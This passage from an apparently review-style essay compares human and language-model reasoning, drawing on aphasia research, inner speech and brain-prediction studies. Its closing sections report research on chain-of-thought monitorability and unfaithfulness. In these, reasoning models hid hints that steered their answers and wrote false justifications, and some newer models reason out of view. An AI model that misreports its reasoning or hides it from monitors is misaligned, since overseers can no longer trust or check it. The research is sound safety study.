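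S.A. took part in all three studies, so this evidence comes from very few people. Kean and colleagues reply that such severe aphasia is rare, and that people with milder forms might be reasoning with the language they have left. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires grammatical sentences, but it is much weaker evidence about how healthy people usually reason, since S.A. had had about thirty years to find other ways of solving problems. These men also kept part of their vocabulary (S.A. could match 60 of 66 spoken words to pictures), so single words could still have played some role.

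Inner speech may also survive aphasia. In the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants reported often talking to themselves silently, and one described seeing words as if on a teleprompter. Varley and colleagues raise the possibility that language and mathematics share a mechanism for handling structure, which aphasia cuts off from words but not from numbers. The scans count against this, because the areas that process sentence structure are mostly inactive during arithmetic.

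### Evidence that reasoning suffers without language

Larger studies of stroke patients point the other way. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 people with aphasia and 23 without it after left-hemisphere strokes. When asked to put pictures in order to tell a story, which takes some reasoning, the people with aphasia averaged 34.8% and the others 60.8%. When asked to point out what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning, they averaged 49.0% and 68.5%. After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and lesion size, only the difference on the story task was statistically significant. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning.

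The contrast between the tasks is not very convincing. The groups differed by 26 percentage points on the story task and by almost 20 on the missing-part task. More of the people with aphasia scored in the clinically impaired range on the missing-part task (18.9%) than on the story task (13.5%). Their lesions were also about four times as large on average, and a stroke that destroys language areas often damages nearby areas too. Kean and colleagues therefore give more weight to people who lose one ability and keep the other. Baldo's team had earlier found that people with aphasia did badly on Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a pattern test, but S.A. got all 36 items right.

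Baldo and colleagues also describe Chelsea, a woman with hearing loss from birth who encountered language only when she received hearing aids at 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tests but much worse on those that required reasoning. People may need language to learn to reason, even if adults can later do without it, but a person without language also misses most of what other people could have taught her. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) write in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that deaf people who grew up with little or no language can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. They add that good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning, since people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often speak almost normally despite an intellectual disability.

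Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, disputes the conclusion that language is mainly for communication, arguing that it creates thoughts and serves primarily for communicating with oneself. This could be true of some thoughts, but anyone who claims it of all thoughts has to explain how people like S.A. can infer a new rule when they can't tell who killed whom in a four- or five-word sentence.

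### Inner speech and verbal interference

Words could be useful for reasoning without being necessary. When researchers interrupt people at random moments and ask what is in their minds, people report inner speech about 20% of the time on average, according to *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, though individuals vary a lot. Fedorenko argues in Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026) that inner speech can't be critical for complex thought, because a fair number of people report having none.

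Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhymed, but no worse at switching between tasks, which some psychologists had thought relied on silent self-instruction. These differences suggest that the reports reflect something real. But the first group reported little inner speech rather than none, and Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, objects that nobody has shown that anyone lacks it completely. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* replies to both that the absence of inner speech is an experience, not a theoretical construct, so what matters most is describing it accurately. The aphasia studies are better evidence than Fedorenko's argument because they don't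 depend on such reports being right.

Verbal interference experiments test whether people use words to do a task, without asking them about their experience. Participants do the task while repeating either a word or speech that they hear, which makes it hard to use inner speech for anything else. If they do worse, they may have been using words for it. In the systematic review *Verbal interference paradigms*, Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan found that words probably help people remember things that have names, remind themselves what to do and keep track of mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that words help with visual problems whose parts are hard to name, or with understanding what other people think.

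Kean and colleagues object that repeating words is also distracting in itself, so to show that language matters, an experiment needs a second, non-verbal distraction that is equally difficult but impairs performance less. They also point out that repeating syllables occupies brain areas that control and perceive speech, which are separate from the language network. If people do worse while repeating syllables, it could therefore be because they were rehearsing sounds to remember something, not reasoning with the meanings or grammar of words.

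### Counting without number words

The best case for words as a tool for thinking comes from exact numbers. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for them. In *Number as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked Pirahã adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread. Participants made almost no errors when they could pair the objects one by one, so they understood exact equality. When the experimenter hid the spools before participants laid out the balloons, they made errors that grew with the number of spools.

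The Mundurukú, also in Brazil, have number words only up to about five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues found in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004) that Mundurukú speakers were about as good as French speakers at approximately comparing and adding large collections of dots. But they had trouble with exact subtraction when the starting number was more than four or five, even though the answer was always 0, 1 or 2. They had words for these small answers, but not for the larger numbers they had to keep in mind while subtracting.

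These groups differ from most others in schooling and daily life as well as in vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of words. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal Interference Suppresses Exact Numerical Representation*, therefore tested English speakers while interference kept them from counting verbally. The speakers estimated instead, as the Pirahã did. An equally difficult non-verbal distraction did not have this effect, so the study meets Kean and colleagues' main requirement.

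This is compatible with the arithmetic of S.A. and S.O., who handled large exact numbers despite poor number words, because they had digits. The Pirahã have neither digits nor number words. To keep a large number exact, people seem to need some learned symbol, such as "nine", "9" or perhaps an imagined abacus. Kean and colleagues allow that words can store intermediate results, as digits and diagrams do. Written tokens play a similar role for a language model, but people have many other ways to carry a result forward. People therefore don't do all their reasoning in language, though they can use it to carry some results between steps.

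### A language of thought and its rivals

Even if people can reason without English, the concepts they use might still be word-like. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that they are. To learn what "dog" means, a child has to guess which things the word applies to and check the guess against examples. The child must already be able to represent that guess, and can't do so in a first language they are still learning, so there must be an earlier system of mental symbols. Infants and animals also solve problems, so they would need one too.

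Fodor's argument assumes that learning means forming and testing explicit guesses. If learning instead gradually adjusts connections between neurons, a child might learn a word without first representing its meaning in symbols. Fodor also had to accept that most simple concepts are innate, which few people find plausible.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave a different argument in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This makes sense if both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order, as the two sentences do. If each thought were a separate, unstructured pattern, someone might be able to think one but not the other.

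In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) make the hypothesis easier to test by listing six properties of a language of thought. It has separate parts, and each part stays the same whatever role it fills. It applies properties and relations to things, has logical operators such as "not" and "or", and represents abstract categories, and its contents can be used in many kinds of inference. They claim that these properties tend to occur together in many areas of the mind, but not that all thought has this format.

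Some of their evidence comes from visual memory. People who forget an object's colour often still remember its orientation, which suggests that the mind stores colour and orientation separately rather than as one picture. They also cite an experiment in which one-year-olds saw that a hidden object was one of two things and then learned that it wasn't the first. The infants looked longer if it turned out not to be the second either, as if they had expected the second by elimination. Kean and colleagues caution that other researchers have found that children as old as two and a half fail simple problems of this type. Infants might also succeed by imagining both possibilities and discarding one, without a symbol for "or".

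The oldest alternative to the idea that people reason in words is that they reason in mental images. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. For matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second for the same orientation to four seconds or more for a half turn. People seemed to turn one object in their minds at a steady speed. If they had instead compared lists of symbols describing the shapes, there would be no obvious reason for larger angles to take longer.

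Pylyshyn replied that people might use symbols and update the angle in small steps, because they know how real objects turn. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone can't show which format people use, since a suitable process can make symbols behave like images and vice versa. The same problem arises with the two programs that produced the same Catalan numbers by different methods. Still, these data favour images for this task, because the image account predicted the straight line, while the symbolic account needed an extra assumption to explain it.

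Mental models are small-scale representations of a situation whose parts are arranged like the things they stand for. Suppose a cup is to the right of a plate, a knife is to the left of the plate, a fork is in front of the knife and a spoon is in front of the plate. Only one layout is possible, and the fork is to the left of the spoon. If the cup is instead to the left of the plate, the fork is still to the left of the spoon, but the cup and the knife could be in either order. Someone who applied logical rules could ignore the cup in both cases and would find them equally hard, but someone who imagined layouts would need two in the second case. In *Spatial Reasoning*, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (1989) found that people made more mistakes with the second type of problem, which favours models over rules for spatial deduction.

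Distributed codes represent a concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which also contributes to other patterns. Similar concepts can have similar patterns, which helps explain why people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. Such a code may also have separate parts. In *Geometry of Sequence Working Memory in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex*, Xie and colleagues (2022) recorded neurons in monkeys that were remembering a sequence of up to three locations. The same population of neurons held all the locations, but each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the pattern of activity, nearly independent of the others. The code could therefore represent the same location as first or second without confusing the two, much as a sentence can use the same word as subject or object. Distributed codes are incompatible with symbols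 only if they lack this kind of structure.

Fedorenko told Nautilus that the field's best guess is a probabilistic language of thought, in which thoughts resemble short pieces of computer code that can also represent uncertainty. The rules in Kean and colleagues' number task fit this description well because each can be written as a short program, but people needn't be running such a program in their heads when they do the task. In brain scans, guessing the rules engaged the multiple-demand network, whereas verbal deduction engaged other frontal and parietal areas, but the location of activity doesn't reveal the format of the thought. People probably use more than one format. Evidence from mental rotation and spatial deduction favours images and mental models, while people's ability to recombine concepts freely favours something with word-like parts.

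### How much people can report about their own reasoning

People can be wrong about how they reason, so simply asking them is unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

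Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier gave a hint by brushing against a cord so that it moved. People typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by choosing a cause that seems plausible.

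Split-brain patients, who have had the main connection between their hemispheres cut to treat epilepsy, provide a more dramatic example. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a chicken claw in the half of his visual field processed by his left hemisphere and a snowy scene in the half processed by his right. When asked to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snowy scene, and he explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

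People with intact brains can do something similar. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that such studies rely on the wrong kind of report. People can't report a cause they never noticed, and when asked why they did something, they have to infer an answer. But they can say what they are attending to while they work. A person multiplying 36 by 24 aloud might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". This is good evidence that 24 was an intermediate result, but it doesn't show how the person knew that four sixes are 24, because that answer came to mind directly.

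Speaking might also change the reasoning it is supposed to reveal. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance. But people who had to explain or justify their thoughts as they worked did better than people who worked in silence, so explanations are a less reliable guide to how people would have reasoned silently.

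## People and models compared on the same problems

People's explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable, so researchers also give people and models the same problems and compare how much work each problem takes, which mistakes they make, or how brain activity relates to the model's activations. A match might mean that people and models use similar procedures, but quite different procedures can also produce a match.

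### Response times and token counts

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues. They used seven types of problem: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, judgements of whether statements are consistent, chains of relations, intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same rule to a new grid.

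For people, the researchers measured response time. A model's processing time depends mostly on its hardware, so they counted the tokens in its chain of thought instead, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Within each type, they then calculated

r = Corr(log tokens, log response time)

over all the problems. An r of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an r of 0 that there is no linear relationship. Because of the logarithms, a doubling counts the same whether it is from 2 to 4 seconds or from 20 to 40.

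*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token counts and people's response times averaged r = 0.57 within problem types. Token counts therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in response times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). When de Varda's team compared the averages for whole types, r was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. But this figure is based on only seven points, and the types differ in many ways, including how much there is to read.

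Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed the influence of length. The study tested abduction, the kind of reasoning that Floridi and colleagues say models only imitate. Each of 120 people read the beginning and end of 40 short stories and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, rather than that he jumped up in front of everyone.

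Problem length alone correlated with people's response times at 0.67. After Arthur controlled for it, the correlations between token counts and response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for 35% of the variation that wasn't noise. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the correlation may not depend much on the training that turned V3 into a reasoning model.

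Arthur argues that abduction is a stricter test than syllogisms because the form of the question doesn't show how hard it is, so a model can't simply have learned to write more when it sees a difficult form. This makes the match between people and models harder to dismiss as a learned habit of the model, but it doesn't show how people or models compare possible explanations.

### Disputes about the match

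Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that the number of tokens a model writes may not measure how much work a problem requires. When they varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six problem types, even with no chain of thought. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, which took people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more on harder problems because developers train them on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions.

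Other results count against this explanation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examined models trained to copy R1's written reasoning. Their average correlation with people was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for R1, which suggests that copying long solutions is not enough to produce the match. Extra effort can also improve accuracy on problems that are hard enough. On the one-third of Arthur's questions that people found hardest, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B got 69% right at its high effort setting and 54% at its low one.

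Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting affects the match between people and models. They ran both GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of de Varda's seven problem types, all but ARC. The correlation across types was about 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within types barely changed. Hu and Wang conclude that training determines how a model distributes its tokens between problems, while the effort setting only sets an upper limit.

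However, the setting made little difference to how much the models wrote, and almost none in arithmetic. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their methods that an unchanged match is uninformative if the length of the reasoning doesn't change. The study therefore doesn't show that the match would hold under a real change in effort.

Their analysis of arithmetic is more informative. They compared easier and harder sums, for example with two or three numbers, or with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the kind of sum that took people longer. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference. A general tendency to write at length doesn't easily explain such detail. But carrying adds a step to many methods of addition, so this match doesn't show which method people or models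 use.

### Two ways to sort cards

Sorting shows how different procedures can have matching costs. Suppose Ann and Ben each have to put a pile of numbered cards in order. Ann takes one card at a time and inserts it into a sorted row, comparing it with the cards already there from right to left until she finds its place. Ben sorts the cards into pairs, merges the pairs into sorted groups of four, then merges those into groups of eight, and so on. To merge two groups, he repeatedly compares their lowest remaining cards and takes the lower one. They need this many comparisons:

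| Cards | Ann, reverse order | Ben, reverse order | Ann, already in order | Ben, already in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| 16 | 120 | 32 | 15 | 32 |
| 32 | 496 | 80 | 31 | 80 |

Ann and Ben both take longer with more cards. When the cards start in reverse order, the correlation between the logarithms of their numbers of comparisons is above 0.99, higher than de Varda's figure across problem types. Yet their methods are quite different, which an observer could discover by changing the order of the cards while keeping their number the same. With 32 cards, Ann makes 496 comparisons if they start in reverse order but only 31 if they are already sorted, while Ben makes 80 in either case.

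In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) looked for a similar difference in de Varda's data by comparing attempts at the same problem. ARC puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer chains of thought from models, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. But when people attempted the same puzzle, those who solved it typically spent about a quarter longer than those who failed, whereas models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

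Some people apparently gave up early. In the quickest quarter of failed human attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. When models failed, they often kept writing, and their text contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length.

Wang's results for intuitive problems showed the same pattern, but those for chains of relations depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors on those problems. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the results compare different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. The ARC result is still good evidence that people and models differ in when they stop. They could still use similar steps before stopping, just as two people using the same method can differ in how long they keep trying.

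The match also varies between models. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) tested whether models write more when they have to pair things that go against a common association, just as people respond more slowly to such pairs. R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did, but on the tests for race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more for the pairs that fit the association.

### Shared mistakes

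Mistakes might be more informative than how much effort a problem takes, because there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong. For example, many people accept the argument that all students are readers and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. People are much less likely to accept the argument if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", so that the conclusion is that some students are professors. Both versions are invalid for the same reason: the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students.

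In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and several models new problems of this kind. Both accepted invalid arguments too readily when the conclusion was believable. Even after the researchers accounted for believability and validity, the same individual problems tended to be hard for both.

Critics often take such errors as a sign that a model only matches patterns. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) point out that this assumes people reason in a more principled way. They compare people's errors in everyday reasoning with those of 25 models. The criticism fails if people make the same errors and we still say that they reason. But shared errors don't show that people and models reach their answers in the same way. Ann and Ben sort numbers by different methods, but both would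 put 10 before 9 if they compared numbers digit by digit from the left, as one alphabetises words.

For syllogisms, the shared element could be beliefs about the world, which models learn from human writing. A belief could make a believable conclusion easier to accept by affecting how someone reads the premises, which possibilities they consider, or whether they check a conclusion that sounds right. Studdiford and Lupyan also searched the models for the attention heads that drive their answers, but nobody can yet run the same search in a human brain.

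Some human errors have largely disappeared from recent models. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D, but many choose 3 instead of 7. Lampinen's team found that large models already did better than people on this task and made different errors. On a modified version in English, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports 100% correct answers for Gemini, 98.3% for Claude, 84.9% for ChatGPT and 19.0% for people. In Russian, however, ChatGPT scored 45.3%, slightly below people tested in that language.

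An older comparison, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that OpenAI's models began to make people's typical intuitive errors as they grew larger, but that ChatGPT no longer made them. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports a similar difference between people and models in causal reasoning. If wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler, learning that it rained should make the sprinkler a less likely cause. People typically lower their estimate of the sprinkler's likelihood too little, but most of the models tested did not share this bias.

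Newer models answer more like people than older ones do when a question has no single right answer. For *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the experiments ask for judgements, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Newer and larger models matched people's average answers more closely, but even the best accounted for only 59% of the variation in experiments that used text. The answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers.

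In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) find a gap between how people and some models interpret sentences with "if". When Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, people infer that he gets nothing if he doesn't. When she says there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, they infer that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry. Strict logic supports neither inference. Across four languages, people generally drew both, while some of the 25 models kept to strict logic and others interpreted both kinds of sentence in the same way. Neither training for reasoning nor architecture predicted which models did better. The study compares models from different families, so it can't show how the ability develops from one generation to the next.

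A model can also fit people closely on ordinary problems and differ greatly from them on extreme ones. Researchers trained the language model Centaur on people's choices in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that Centaur's uncertainty about those choices also helped to predict how long people took to make them. But Vankov and colleagues cite a test of short-term memory in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly. Most people manage about seven, so Centaur's way of remembering digits lacks the limit that shapes human performance.

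### Predicting brain activity from activations

Brain recordings measure activity during the task, so they might seem to come closer to showing the procedure people use. In a typical study, people read or listen to passages in a scanner while researchers record the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. The researchers then run a language model on the same passages and test how well its activations predict the recordings.

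AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, describe the usual calculation, which is called ridge regression. Let X be a table with one row for each sentence and one column for each selected unit in the model, and let y be a voxel's responses to the same sentences. The regression looks for the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the prediction error. The second part penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ, so that the regression is less likely to fit noise. The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to new passages and correlate these predictions with the recordings. They divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, which is how well other people's recordings predict the same person's. If the correlation is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, the model's score is 0.5.

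Several choices can inflate the score. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, sentences from the same passage end up in both, and their shared topic can improve the regression's predictions. When AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training set, the raw scores of trained models fell by half. Using more units also gives the regression more predictors, which favours large models. When the researchers selected the same number of units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the score. Under centered kernel alignment, an alternative measure of similarity, a model scored about as brain-like on random tokens as on the real text.

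Even untrained models, whose weights are random, scored about half as high as trained ones. They can't have learned any human-like procedure, but their design combines information from several words, and averaging the words' vectors also helped to predict brain activity. A model can also predict activity from the wrong property of what people see or read. Vankov and colleagues cite Brain-Score, a benchmark for models that recognise objects in pictures, where the predictions depended largely on the backgrounds.

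AlKhamissi and colleagues also followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' fit to the language network generally peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time they mastered grammar. Their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning continued to improve long afterwards. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that as models learned grammar, a difference emerged between how well they predicted activity in the left and right hemispheres, but this difference didn't follow their progress in arithmetic. These fits are therefore better evidence about language than about reasoning, especially since the language network responds little when people do arithmetic.

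A model could fit activity well in the brain areas that people use for reasoning without following the same procedure as the brain. Ann's row and Ben's groups contain the same cards, so someone who recorded both could predict a lot about one from the other. Regression makes such predictions easier, because it can give any weight to any unit, whether or not the model uses that unit as the brain does.

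*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond correlation by training some models to lose their fit to brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language. Control models received similar training that preserved the fit. The models that lost the fit did worse on linguistic tests. This suggests that the information that predicts brain activity also matters for a model's command of language. People and models could still process a sentence differently, even if both need the same information about it.

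## Experiments on the reasoning that models write down

Models tend to write more on problems that take people longer, but the length of a chain of thought doesn't show what the text does. Researchers have therefore tested whether a different text would have led to a different answer (dependence) and whether the text reports the factors that produced the answer (faithfulness). A text can have either property without the other. It might carry forward numbers that the model needs without showing how the model got them, like the output of the Catalan programs. Or the model might work out the answer silently and then write a correct derivation that it didn't need.

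### Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

Suppose James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and someone asks a model how many metres that makes. The model writes "3 × 60 = 180, and 180 × 3 = 540" and answers 540. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models depended on such text by cutting it short, adding mistakes and rewording it, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. For James's sprints, the tests would look like this:

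| Change | Example | What happens if the answer depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Stop after "3 × 60 = 180" and demand an answer | The model does worse than with the full text |
| Add a mistake | Replace 180 with 190 and let the model continue | It answers 570 instead of 540 |
| Paraphrase | "One session covers 180 metres" | It still answers 540 if it uses the meaning, but perhaps not if it uses the exact wording |

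Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. Later results agree, since Vankov's team found little dependence for most of the problem types it tested, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a lot for ProsQA.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. A model that reads 190 and still answers 540 may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. If truncating the text doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need the missing steps, but it might have used them if they had been there. A changed answer is better evidence that the model depends on the text, although the edit also gives the model a text it wouldn't have written. Another difficulty is that a model may still contain information after researchers delete the sentence that states it. Young describes a method that addresses this by leaving the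 text unchanged and training the model to unlearn the content of one step. Different measures often give conflicting results for the same texts, so a model's score on one of them shouldn't be treated as a measure of its faithfulness in general.

### Answers without written steps

The simplest way to test whether a model depends on written reasoning is to make it answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that recent models can, without writing anything first, answer questions that link two or three facts. The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas has two links, and asking which river flows through that capital would add a third. A correct answer is evidence that the model worked through the steps without writing them down only if it couldn't have learned the connection directly, as it might have with a pair as familiar as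 Dallas and Austin.

Greenblatt also tried 907 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions, on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The model solved 45% of them without written steps. It probably hadn't memorised most of the answers, because it did worse on harder problems. Greenblatt avoided several better-known collections because the model scored 80 to 90% on them regardless of difficulty.

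Greenblatt then gave the model filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which contain nothing about the problem. The model can use the extra positions to work in parallel, but not to take more steps in sequence. Filler therefore helps most when the work divides into independent parts. For example, a model looking for three numbers in a list that add up to zero could check different combinations at different positions. In earlier experiments, small transformers trained on artificial tasks sometimes did as well with dots as with a real chain of thought. Ordinary language models of that time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on standard tests.

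Newer models do gain from filler text. When the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, Opus 4.5 solved 51% of problems instead of 45%. Dots raised its score to 50%, and 300 words of meaningless placeholder text raised it to 51%. Repeating the problem several times worked equally well. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably from filler or repetition.

The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to work on the problem, so a reader suggested that the model might only be responding to a hint that it should do well. Greenblatt changed the explanation and got almost the same scores, which makes the extra positions the more likely cause of the improvement. It is still unclear what the model does at those positions. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt says the results are consistent with filler helping only with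 arithmetic.

The ability to answer without written steps is closely related to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Developers measure how well it does this by its perplexity on text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(tᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave token i based on the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if each token were one of eight equally likely options.

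OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer draganover, also collects evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with this ability. A likely reason is that ordinary text leaves out many steps. A textbook may state the result of a calculation without the working, and a model can predict that result better if it can do the calculation within a forward pass.

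This ability has probably grown quickly during 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's perplexity figures and proposed that all developers use the measure to compare their models. The figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but improve greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI measured them on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way it measured them may partly explain this pattern.

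OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve how well it reasons without written steps. According to a press report cited by draganover, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers as the recurrent-depth models do. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' impression that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, which would fit the press report.

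### Whether the text says what produced the answer

To tell whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers need to know what the influence was, so they can plant one themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by adding an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that models often followed such cues without mentioning them.

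In 2025 Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, while others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers looked at the cases in which the hint had affected the answer and calculated

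faithfulness rate = cases in which the text acknowledges the hint ÷ all cases in which the hint changed the answer

Claude mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases, and R1 did so in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

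Anthropic expected that a model trained on harder problems would make more use of its written reasoning and therefore mention hints more often. Training on difficult mathematics and programming made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer includes a hint pointing to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

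This example is stronger evidence against the text than the average rates are. The model would never have produced its argument for fish without the hint, so the argument gives a false cause as well as omitting a real one. People do much the same when they explain choices that they didn't make. An omission alone is weaker evidence, because an explanation can be accurate and still leave out a cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a text may mention a hint that had no real influence on the reasoning, so searching for particular words can mislead in both directions.

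Newer studies have found much higher rates, at least for some models. Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and similar hints, all of them pointing to wrong answers. Young assessed the texts in two ways. One was to ask another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other was to search first for telltale words, such as "professor", and to send only the remaining texts to a panel of three models. These are the results for half of the models:

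| Model | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
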